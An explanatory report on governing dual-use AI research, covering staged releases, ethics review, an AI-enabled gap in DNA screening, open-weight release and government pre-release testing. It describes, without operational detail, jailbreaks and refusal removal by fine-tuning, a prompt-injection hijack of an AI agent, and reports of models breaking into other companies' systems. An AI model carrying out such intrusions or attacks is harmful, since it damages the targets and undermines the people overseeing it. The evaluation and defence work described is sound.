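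Many machine-learning researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get publicity. They also complained that academics couldn't check claims about a model they couldn't run, while a rich government could build its own. GPT-2 is feeble compared with today's models, which makes the original warnings look overblown. The staged release is easier to defend as a chance to practise the procedure while mistakes would do little harm. OpenAI's partners produced useful measurements during the nine-month release, and two other research groups adopted staged releases. But OpenAI alone chose what to hold back, who got early access and when to stop, and no outside body could have overruled it.

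### Recommendations and ethics review

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies, universities and civil society groups, tried to turn such one-off decisions into habits. *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), which it published, makes six recommendations. Individual researchers should disclose more in their papers and make it normal to discuss the consequences of their work. Research leaders should review those consequences earlier and praise staff who spot bad ones. Conferences and journals should ask peer reviewers to consider consequences and set up a separate review for risky papers. Only the separate review might stop a paper, and the Partnership has no power to make any conference adopt it.

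NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, has run the best-known test of conference review. In 2020 it required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, including possible harms, and sent papers that worried reviewers to ethics specialists. The organisers rejected four of the more than 9,000 submissions on ethical grounds. In 2021 NeurIPS dropped the compulsory statement and covered broader impact in a checklist instead. The current checklist includes a question about safeguards for data or models with a high risk of misuse, and authors may answer "no" if they explain why.

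Four rejections is a small number, but it doesn't show whether the requirement worked, because some researchers may have changed or withheld a paper before submitting it. Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues analysed the statements from the 2020 conference in *AI Ethics Statements* (2022) and concluded that such a requirement needs better incentives, clearer guidance and more open discussion. Researchers who want a finished project accepted have little reason to dwell on its dangers.

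Review at the funding stage, when researchers can still change a project's design, has somewhat better results. Stanford University tried making ethics review a condition of certain AI grants, as Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2021) describe in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research at the Time of Funding*. Of the researchers who went through the review and answered a survey, 58% said it had influenced the design of their project. These are self-reports from one university, and some researchers may have wanted to please their funders.

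In *Assessing dual use risks in AI research*, Brenneis (2025) argues for the same shift. He recommends risk assessment early in a project, checklists, and pre-registration, in which researchers record their plans before starting. He also wants research ethics committees, like those in medicine, to consider dual use. These committees would need new expertise and also a new mandate, because they exist to protect study participants, whereas the victims of a misused model probably had nothing to do with the research. Under US federal rules, ethics committees should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained among the risks they weigh.

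Others think that all this review is useless unless somebody can say no. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, are mainly concerned with military uses of AI, and they argue that universities and companies produce ethics statements that let everyone show concern while changing nothing. They illustrate this with a formula for the share of responsibility that anyone can actually enforce in a chain of $n$ actors, each of whom coordinates with probability $\alpha$:

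$$\rho = \frac{\alpha^{\,n-1}}{n}$$

With their default values of six actors and $\alpha = 0.95$, the share is about 13%. With a binding veto it is 100%, but they assume that figure, so the model is not evidence for their argument. The argument still has some force, because each party to a publication decision can assume that another will object. But vetoes can also stop good work, as they did more often than not when each of the five laboratories in the earlier example had one. Sahoo and colleagues try to limit this problem with a veto that would have fixed triggers and a right of appeal, and would apply to the transfer and deployment of a technology but not to inquiry or publication.

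### A flaw in DNA screening

*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) found that freely available AI software could redesign dangerous proteins in ways that DNA suppliers' screening software did not reliably detect. Researchers from Microsoft, DNA suppliers, makers of screening software and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, worked together on the paper. They handled the finding much as security researchers handle a software flaw.

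In October 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann wrote up the problem as a case study for a workshop and shared it privately with a few contacts, including government officials. The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025) reports that the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council came to the workshop and advised them not to distribute the paper. They also took the problem to suppliers, who tested their systems and confirmed it.

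The suppliers acted quickly on the warning. Wittmann recalled in a Microsoft Research podcast that the major screening systems had a fix within one or two weeks. The team then spent months checking that the fix worked for a wider range of proteins. Around July 2024 it informed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group of more than 40 companies and organisations, and pointed its members to the updated software. A small fraction of the redesigned proteins still got through, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. Because nobody made the proteins, it is unknown how many would have been harmful.

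Deciding what to tell everyone else took much longer, between a year and a half and two years by Wittmann's account. The team consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some said nobody could build defences without the details, and others said nobody should ever share them. The team posted a cautious version of the paper online in December 2024. *Science* rejected the first version submitted to it because, according to The Tech, the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the work. Horvitz recalled that the peer reviewers wanted some of the sensitive details the team had withheld.

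The researchers faced the same conflict as in 2012, but they built a channel for sharing sensitive material, which the bird flu papers had lacked. They published the main findings and gave IBBIS control of the rest, in three tiers. The first holds the redesigned protein sequences, the second adds which of them the screening software caught, and the third holds the computer code. To sort the material, they asked how much easier each item would make an attacker's work, given that a skilled person could already rebuild the process from public tools. This test of marginal risk let them publish more than they had in 2024. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS, one of the researchers, said that people she spoke to in January 2025 had found even the 2024 version more convincing than other warnings about AI and biology, because it contained data. When the full paper came out, she was still waiting to see how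 readers would react to the added material.

Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, written by Horvitz, describes how applicants get access. They give their name, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes non-disclosure terms. IBBIS can declassify material as the risk falls, and another organisation would take over if IBBIS closed. Microsoft funded the arrangement with an endowment. *Science* accepted the plan, and Horvitz believes it was the first leading journal to endorse tiered access for dangerous information.

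So IBBIS, a private non-profit, decides who may see the evidence. Microsoft helped design the terms and funds the arrangement, and IBBIS's technical lead is one of the paper's co-authors. The funding is an endowment, which gives Microsoft less leverage than yearly payments would. Alexanian said that IBBIS means to admit most people who have a reason for wanting the data and either a recognisable institution or a good explanation for lacking one. IBBIS tells rejected applicants why and lets them reply, but Microsoft and IBBIS have described no appeal to an outside body. A government office could offer one, though foreign scientists might trust it less.

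Restricting access to the data makes replication harder. Anyone can read the paper and judge its reasoning, but only approved applicants can rerun the analysis with the original data. Depending on the agreement, a scientist who finds a mistake may be unable to publish the sequences that prove it. Researchers outside well-known institutions have to explain themselves before they can start. Replication is still easier than it would have been with the vague version that *Science* turned down, which nobody could have reproduced.

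The delay may matter more. By the time the paper appeared, the AI tools it had tested were two years old. James Diggans of the supplier Twist Bioscience, another of the researchers, suggested repeating the study every six months. Wittmann hoped that other teams could reuse the arrangement and skip the year and a half of argument. They would still need to warn someone who could fix the problem. In this case, a small group of suppliers and software makers could fix their own systems before the public heard anything, but there may be nobody who can do the same for a model that writes convincing lies.

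## Deciding whether to release model weights

Microsoft and its partners were able to publish their paper on DNA screening while leaving the risky sequences with a committee. Developers can't divide model weights in this way, because the same weights produce both the useful and the dangerous abilities of a model. Companies, researchers and legislators therefore disagree about whether developers should publish weights at all.

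### From fully closed to fully open

Developers have options between withholding a model and releasing its weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts the AI systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022 into six levels of access.

| Level | What outsiders get | What the developer can still do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only a description | Everything | Google's image generator Imagen |
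| Staged | Larger versions, step by step | Stop before the next step | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | A website or app that answers their requests | Filter requests, close accounts | The image generator Midjourney |
| Cloud access | A connection from their own software to the model | Filter requests, limit volume, track use | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights | Publish a newer version | Meta's language model OPT-175B |
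| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | Publish a newer version | BLOOM, a language model by over 1,000 researchers |

With each step down the table, outsiders can study and audit a system better, but the developer has less control over misuse. Solaiman found that large companies mostly kept their strongest models closed, while smaller groups founded on principles of openness published theirs. Chinese companies have since changed that pattern and now dominate open-weight AI, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*.

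An open-weight model isn't necessarily open source. Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* that the most influential definition of open-source AI requires that anyone may use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose, and that the developer describe the training data in detail. Companies advertise many models as open that don't meet this definition, which critics call "open-washing". For misuse, however, the weights matter most, since they are all that someone needs to run the model.

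Most of the dispute concerns the step from cloud access to downloadable weights, because a developer can't recall copies that others have downloaded. It can ask websites to stop distributing the weights, but users can keep sharing them with each other.

Further training can undo a published model's refusals for a tiny fraction of what the original training cost. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute found in 2025 that techniques for preventing such tampering were still insufficient. As Gomes points out, closed models have the same weakness wherever the provider lets customers retrain them, but the provider can inspect what customers do or withdraw the service.

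Model weights can also become public without the developer intending it. Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only through its own servers so that it could release the weights later, but someone leaked them after 12 days.

Because of these facts, a developer cannot undo a mistaken release, though it can correct a mistaken decision to withhold a model by publishing it later. That is a good reason to wait if waiting will bring better evidence. It is a much weaker reason when an equally dangerous model is already available to everyone, so a developer also has to ask how much its own release would add to the risk.

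### Marginal risk, step by step

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) focuses on marginal risk, the extra risk of misuse that an open model creates compared with closed models or older technology. (A foundation model is a general model that others adapt to many tasks.) The paper proposes six steps for estimating marginal risk and works through an example from computer security, in which attackers use a model to find software flaws automatically.

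1. *Identify the threat.* The analyst names the misuse, the people who might attempt it and their resources. Here they range from a lone hacker to a state, and the method is to search a program for a flaw that lets them in.
2. *Describe the existing risk without open models.* Attackers have long had free tools for this, including "fuzzers", which feed a program masses of unusual inputs until something breaks.
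3. *Describe the existing defences.* Defenders run the same tools on their own software, arrange protection in layers and pay outsiders who report flaws.
4. *Look for evidence of added risk.* In early 2024 the researchers knew of no case in which attackers had succeeded in this with an open model. Nor was it clear that closed models were much safer, because a provider can't easily tell an attacker's request to find a flaw from a defender's.
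5. *Ask how easily defenders could respond to the new risk.* Language models were already helping defenders to test more of their code and to explain malicious software.
6. *State the assumptions.* The analysis assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and pay to use them, and that better models would not shift the balance dramatically.

The 25 researchers concluded that the marginal risk in this case was low. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found that six of the studies were incomplete. Those six weren't necessarily wrong, but none showed that open models had increased the danger. Some of the researchers worked for organisations that publish open models, such as Meta and EleutherAI, but the steps are just as useful to critics of openness.

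The cyber conclusion is out of date. In August 2026 Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report on US policy, noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently admitted that their models had broken into other companies' systems. Those models were closed, but in July 2026 UK AISI estimated that two Chinese open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the leading closed ones on cyber tasks. A new analysis would have to drop the assumption of a stable balance. The answer would probably depend on the target, since a company that can install patches within days is much better protected than a hospital whose equipment hasn't been updated for years.

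### Beginners in a biology laboratory

In biology, a person with little laboratory experience might want to make a dangerous virus from its published genetic sequence. Without open models, this person can already find much of the relevant information on the internet, and Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies in which language models did not significantly improve access to such information. Existing defences include DNA suppliers' checks, which have the gaps described earlier, and the difficulty of making the virus. Developing a vaccine as a new defence would be slow, but suppliers can improve their checks more quickly.

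The best evidence on added risk comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In summer 2025, the researchers gave 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, eight weeks in a working laboratory. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous requests switched off. Nobody taught the participants the methods or told them which materials to use. They worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus.

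The main measure was whether a participant finished the three core tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%), not a significant difference. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded, but this fell just short of the usual threshold for significance. After seeing the results, the researchers pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

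AI gave beginners no dramatic advantage in mid-2025, but a modest one is quite likely. The trial could easily have missed a moderate effect on the main measure because so few people in either group finished. It also provides little evidence about people who already have some training, or about newer models.

AI may help beginners more with computer-based work than with laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, compares the trial with a 2026 study in which beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Given this difference, good results on computer-based tasks can't replace laboratory evidence, but AI may still help with planning even when laboratory results are poor.

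The trial used closed models with the filters off, so participants had roughly what someone would get from an open-weight model of the same ability. If open models were about four months behind, they reached that level around the end of 2025.

### A baseline that moves

Kapoor and colleagues admit that their steps don't settle whether to release a model. The steps don't weigh benefits against risks, can't account for dangers nobody has thought of, and don't make companies act together.

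A developer's own use of the method shows another problem. In November 2026, the American company Reflection AI published its first open-weight model, Beam. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates the model's effect as "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. The company defines "Limited" as no material change in the balance between attack and defence, and no material expansion of the threat, compared with similar open-weight models. For biology, it tested Beam against 12 other open models.

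The comparison is reasonable for one company, since withholding Beam would not remove the other 12. But Kapoor and colleagues started from the risk without any open models, while Reflection AI's baseline includes all those already released, so each new model becomes part of the next developer's baseline. If ten releases in a row each make an attacker 5% more effective than the one before, each developer adds little, but the attacker ends up 63% more effective ($1.05^{10} \approx 1.63$). Someone outside the companies could guard against this by also comparing each model with the tools available on a fixed date.

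### What a restriction buys

How much a developer gains by withholding a model's weights depends on how soon someone else releases the weights of an equally good model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. UK AISI estimated a gap of four to seven months, but only for cyber tasks.

Both estimates measure the gap in test performance, and the practical gap may be larger or smaller. A model trained on questions like those in the test will look closer to the leading models than it is. Companies also use their strongest models internally before releasing them, so counting from the release date understates their lead.

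Suppose that defenders need $T$ months to prepare for a new capability and start when a closed model first shows it. If open models catch up after $L$ months, attackers who rely on open models have an unprotected target for

$$E = \max(0,\; T - L)$$

months. If the developer had published the weights on the first day, the exposure would have lasted all $T$ months. The preparation times in this table are illustrations, not measurements.

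| What defenders have to do | Exposure if weights come out at once | Exposure with a 4-month lag | Exposure with a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair software that updates automatically (1 month) | 1 month | None | None |
| Repair systems that are hard to update (6 months) | 6 months | 2 months | None |
| Develop and distribute a vaccine (24 months) | 24 months | 20 months | 17 months |

Withholding weights can therefore be very useful in computer security, provided that defenders use the delay to strengthen software. This usually requires giving them early, vetted access to the closed model, which a later section describes. Against a biological threat, the same delay covers only a sixth to a little over a quarter of the time needed. It could still be worthwhile, because each month without a pandemic matters a great deal, but it does not replace a vaccine or better checks on DNA orders.

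The calculation applies to a developer whose model is ahead of every open model. A company whose model only matches those already published gains almost nothing by withholding it. The same is true of countries. A US ban on publishing weights would not bind the Chinese companies that lead the field, so attackers would download a Chinese model instead.

To gain more time than this, governments would have to agree on limits or slow down the companies that are catching up. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China reported that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. They mainly mean distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. If the committees are right, American companies could lengthen the lag by guarding their models' answers better, without any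 rule about weights. But the committees' members favour a tougher line on China, and nobody knows how much longer the lag would be without distillation. Export law can do little about weights that anyone can already download, though Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that it can still work at the right points in the chain.

### What openness is good for

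Scientists need open weights to replicate experiments. Companies regularly retire their closed models, and then no one can repeat published experiments that used them. Researchers who have downloaded a model's weights can rerun an experiment years later. Weights alone don't allow full replication, though. To find out whether a bias came from the training data, for instance, researchers also need that data, which many open-weight developers don't release.

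Independent safety researchers have a similar need, because they can't trace how a model produces an answer, or change its inner workings and see what happens, through a chat window. Other studies, such as simulations of how people abuse each other online, need a model without filters. The DNA-screening study also relied on freely available tools, although someone who meant to exploit the flaw could have obtained the same ones.

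The benefit to poorer countries is probably the most neglected argument for open release in American debates. Gomes cites research showing that only 39 countries host large public cloud centres, and only 30 of them offer specialised AI chips. China and the United States together have nearly as many cloud regions with such chips as the rest of the world. Most other countries can't train a leading model. A health ministry in one of them can send its patients' records to a foreign company, or it can download a smaller open model, adapt it to the local language and run it on its own machines. If rich countries ended open release, they would remove the second option while keeping their own models.

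Releasing weights also limits the power of a few companies. Closed developers decide what their models will discuss and customers have to accept it, whereas anyone with the weights can change the model's behaviour. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* extends this argument to governments, which could more easily interfere with access to information if there were only a few suppliers. It argues that restricting open models is currently more dangerous than the models themselves.

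The benefit has limits. Smith and colleagues observe that even an open model carries its makers' values, and mention that users found the Chinese model DeepSeek would not discuss Tiananmen Square. Releasing weights doesn't make chip manufacturing less concentrated, and a large company can publish a model to draw other developers into its ecosystem. Still, users who dislike DeepSeek's refusal can try to train it out of the model, which customers of a closed model usually can't do.

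### What restriction protects against

The case for restricting release is that it can't be undone, and that people can misuse an open model cheaply and at scale without its developer being able to see or stop them. That cost is falling quickly. Gomes quotes a Stanford University estimate that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT, fell by a factor of more than 280 between November 2022 and October 2024.

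The best-documented harm so far is sexual imagery of real people made without their consent. Kapoor and colleagues also applied their six steps to this harm and found a considerable marginal risk. People could already fake such pictures with Photoshop, but open image models let someone with no skill make them of a particular person, who neither used the model nor had any say in its release. Some of these models run on a phone, so nobody can withdraw them, and the remaining defences are to remove specially adapted versions and the pictures from websites.

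For biological weapons, the argument relies more on where the technology is heading. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, maintains that sufficiently capable AI could help people use publicly available materials to spread infectious diseases. The trial in the biology laboratory gives him little support, but it doesn't refute him, because it tested models from mid-2025. His point has weight because developers can't undo a mistaken release. If an open model is the first to really help beginners, thousands of people will have copied it before anyone finds out.

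The largest models are somewhat harder to misuse because they are harder to run. Beam has about 501 billion parameters, so at one byte each its weights take up about 500 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. Many users will therefore rent access from a hosting company, which knows which models it runs and could look for abuse. But an attacker with money can rent bare servers, where nobody is checking for abuse, and smaller models that are easier to run keep improving.

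Gomes argues that restricting weights would not reduce the danger at all. He predicts that people would turn to smuggled chips, unapproved software and suppliers in countries with looser rules, where nobody can watch them. He cites the smuggling of at least $160 million in restricted Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees used forbidden AI tools. Both show that some people evade controls, but neither concerns a ban on publishing weights. A ban could also stop casual fraudsters even if it did not stop governments. His argument is strongest for countries that would have no lawful alternative.

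### Between open and closed

Delayed release is the simplest compromise. A developer keeps a new model closed while defenders prepare, then publishes the weights. It makes sense to end the delay once an equally good open model exists, because withholding the weights then hinders researchers and protects nobody. For instance, OpenAI's last months of withholding the full GPT-2 gave little protection because others had already published a model of the same size. A delay also works only if nobody steals the weights in the meantime.

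Some developers have tried to release weights only to approved users. Meta did this with its first LLaMA model in 2023, but the weights soon spread to other people. Solaiman considers such restrictions unreliable but not useless, since they still make access harder for casual users. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, look for other ways to achieve the aims of open source, which makes sense when the aim is specific. For example, an outside safety researcher may need to examine a model's inner workings without needing their own copy.

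Developers can filter dangerous information out of the training data, so that an attacker can't recover it by undoing the model's refusals. The method suits specialised knowledge, such as how to make a particular pathogen more harmful, better than general skills. A developer can't remove the ability to find software flaws without also making the model a worse programmer. Filtering also doesn't help if the attacker has the missing documents and gives them to the model. Reflection AI filtered Beam's training data for sexual content and personal information, and it says filters aimed at individual harms will come later.

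It relied more on teaching the model to refuse. In its own tests, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones. One stage of this training raised the rate of refusing harmful requests by 8.3% in relative terms and lowered the rate of answering harmless ones by 10.5%, though a later stage reversed much of both changes. Refusals are useful because most people who download a model will never tamper with it, but they do little against determined attackers who do.

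Gomes would put the controls in the hardware. Chips could verify what they are running and refuse large unapproved jobs, so developers could publish weights widely while someone still checked how people used them. He acknowledges the obstacles, including the many existing chips without such features and the threat to civil liberties, since chips that report on fraudsters could also be used to report on dissidents.

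### American policy since 2024

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to report on the risks and benefits of open models. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published the report in July 2024. The NTIA found too little evidence to justify restrictions but didn't rule them out for the future. It advised the government to collect evidence about the risks and build the capacity to act if they grew.

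President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and his administration has gone from tolerating open weights to promoting them. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan treated openness as a strategic priority. In 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, urged the government in a letter to avoid "premature restrictions". Microsoft, Palantir and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz signed the letter, but Anthropic declined to. Both camps have money at stake, since widespread open models increase demand for Nvidia's chips, while Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed ones.

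The administration is much cooler towards Chinese models. In early September 2026 Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* mentions an order, made public in October, that bars DeepSeek from the systems of federal civilian agencies. In November, the two House committees recommended extending the ban to all Chinese AI models in federal systems and contracts, and proposed a national programme to supply American open-weight developers with computing power. Officials are considering whether to make companies disclose their use of Chinese models, but have stopped short of restricting the models or punishing the companies that make them, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration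 weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

These measures address dependence on a rival and possible hidden flaws in its software. They do almost nothing to prevent misuse, because a criminal can download a Chinese model no matter which models federal agencies or airlines use.

Government testing would address misuse more directly, but open models are exempt. In June 2026 Trump signed an order allowing the government to examine certain models in the 30 days before their release, and on 4 August the White House showed companies its testing plan. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported the exemption the next day in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. According to Xinhua, the plan asks companies to voluntarily submit only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities.

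The exemption spares small developers a burden, and it has some logic, since closed models usually reach a dangerous ability a few months before open models do, so testing them gives early warning. But testing before release is most valuable for open-weight models, because nobody can undo their release. The exemption also deprives the government of evidence that the NTIA's advice to monitor depended on. Xinhua adds that an open-weight model might lose its exemption after a breakthrough in capability. That would help only if somebody discovered the breakthrough before the weights were published, and under this plan only the developer is sure to be looking.

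## Testing models with government evaluators before release

Government evaluators can also look for dangerous abilities if a developer lets them use a model before its release. They know things that most companies don't, such as how hostile states break into networks, and they earn nothing from a launch. Britain and the United States have the most experience with this kind of pre-deployment evaluation. In both countries, developers take part voluntarily.

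### The British and American institutes

The British government set up a £100 million taskforce on advanced AI in 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, at the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park. In February 2025, ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and said it would focus on crime and national security, not bias or free speech. The institute is part of the government's science and technology department and has no legal power to demand models from companies.

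The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in the same month as the British one. It placed the institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that on 29 September 2026 Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

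The American centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a report by the Associated Press. That would put UK AISI's budget at roughly $80 million. By its own count, UK AISI had more than 100 technical staff in 2025. The Associated Press calls the American centre "tiny" and says that people have been leaving it.

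### Agreement and access

A test begins with an agreement between the institute and a developer. The American institute signed its first two in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that these gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after public release, but didn't provide for publishing the tests or cover every leading company. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements on 5 May 2026. The government had also renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, 2026). In June, Meta still hadn't signed, and the White House was pressing it to join, according to *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026).

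A company that has promised to cooperate can still skip or delay a particular test. Google DeepMind released its model Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and later told the magazine *TIME* that UK AISI had received it only after the release. UK AISI could complain but had no other recourse.

The agreement also has to settle what access the evaluators get. The simplest option is to use the model through the developer's servers, as customers do, but this kind of test can mislead. If the model refuses to plan an attack, the evaluators learn that its safeguards worked that time, but not whether it could plan the attack for someone who got past them. Developers therefore often supply a version with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). The American agreements also allow testing in classified facilities and bring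 in specialists from other agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce. This is useful because nuclear weapons experts can recognise dangerous answers that a computer scientist would miss, though they may not be allowed to explain why.

Evaluators need still more information to test safeguards properly. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had given UK AISI unpublished details of how its protections worked and let it see the reasoning of the software that monitors conversations. Evaluators may have only days to find weaknesses that attackers can spend months looking for, and inside information partly makes up for this. But an outside attacker wouldn't have that information, so a weakness found with it may be harder to exploit in practice.

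### Testing what a model can do

Evaluators use tests of increasing realism. The easiest to run are sets of questions or short puzzles with known answers. Before OpenAI released its model o1 in December 2024, the American institute gave it 40 public hacking challenges. The model solved 45%, while the best earlier model in the comparison solved 35%. Such results are easy to repeat, but real intruders have to carry out many steps in sequence and recover from mistakes.

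UK AISI therefore also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model can attack without harming anyone. One range, called "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network. An attacker needs 32 steps to get from initial reconnaissance to full control, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 UK AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview also solved 73% of UK AISI's separate expert-level puzzles, a level at which no model had solved any before April 2025.

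The range has no defenders watching for intruders, and the model isn't penalised for setting off alarms. UK AISI said it therefore couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-protected network. The result is more worrying for small organisations, whose networks may have nobody watching either.

Ten attempts is also a small number. With 3 successes in 10, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. An attacker who can try again is better off than any single figure suggests, since at a rate of 30%, five attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success. Failures are harder still to interpret. If a model fails all $n$ attempts, the highest success rate that remains plausible, at the usual 95% confidence, is

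$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If a model fails a task ten times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, the evaluators would need about 300 failures in a row, and each attempt at a long attack takes time and computing power. Even then, the result would apply only to the instructions and tools they had given the model. Somebody else may find better ones after the release, so a test can give stronger evidence that a model is dangerous than that it is safe.

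The American evaluators concentrate on what officials call "demonstrable risks", such as attacks on the country's infrastructure, according to Rozen and Godoy of Reuters. The emphasis on hacking makes sense partly because hacking is easy to test. Evaluators can check whether a model takes over a simulated network, whereas the nearest equivalent in biology is a trial like the one with 153 beginners, which needed a laboratory for eight weeks.

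### Testing the safeguards and telling the developer

To test safeguards, evaluators try to make the finished product misbehave. They mainly look for universal jailbreaks, single techniques that get a model to answer many different forbidden requests. UK AISI said in December 2025 that it had found weaknesses in every system it had tested. Its experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological questions in one model, and more than 7 hours in another released six months later. A delay of seven hours won't stop a determined group, but it will put off many casual users and give the developer more chances to notice the attempt.

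The evaluators then report their findings to the developer, which is probably the most useful step for safety in the short run. In July 2025 CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates websites and software on a user's behalf. CAISI's engineers found two previously unknown security flaws. By combining them with a trick that takes over the agent's instructions, they could control the computer the agent was using and pose as the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it repaired the flaws within one working day. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on the same product's and GPT-5's safeguards against biological misuse.

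Both accounts come from OpenAI, which had reason to present the partnership well. A company can also ignore a report that would be expensive to act on. A developer can fix a flaw in a website in a day but can't fix a dangerous skill that a model acquired in training that quickly, and has to choose between weaker remedies, such as filters, restricted access or a delay.

### What the public learns, and who decides

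Most results stay private. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some tests of unreleased models, but had published few. Published reports can also come too late to influence the launch. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024, and the two institutes published their joint findings on 18 December.

CAISI has published its findings on Chinese models more freely. In September 2025 it reported that the safest of the DeepSeek models it tested had complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. CAISI didn't need permission to test the models because DeepSeek publishes their weights. The figures are useful to anyone choosing a model, but CAISI will have trouble persuading people in other countries that it is neutral while it publishes bad results mainly about foreign competitors.

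Secrecy has a purpose, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a network would help others do the same, and companies won't hand over unreleased products if rivals can read the results. UK AISI's partial solution is to publish its testing software, Inspect, which anyone can use to run their own evaluations, while keeping many of the test problems private.

The developer alone decides whether to release the model, and neither institute certifies models as safe. A company can truthfully say that government experts tested its model even if they found serious problems, and the public may not learn of those problems unless the experts are allowed and willing to disclose them.

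### DualChem, a test built with a company

Evaluators need good tests as well as access to models, and governments can't easily write all the tests themselves. In autumn 2026 Scale AI, which prepares data and tests for AI developers and governments, published DualChem, the first test to come out of its partnership with CAISSI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes how they divided the work under a research agreement from February 2025. Scale had experience building tests, while the government knew about the risks and chose chemistry as the subject.

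DualChem is a test of 600 questions on topics such as designing and making molecules. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Earlier tests mostly used plainly harmful requests, but DualChem asks about ordinary procedures that might lead to a beneficial or harmful product, so a model should neither answer every question nor refuse every question.

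Scale tested about 30 leading models. They answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. The models' judgments of how risky each question was differed greatly from the experts' judgments. Models usually answered questions even when they recognised them as dual-use. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

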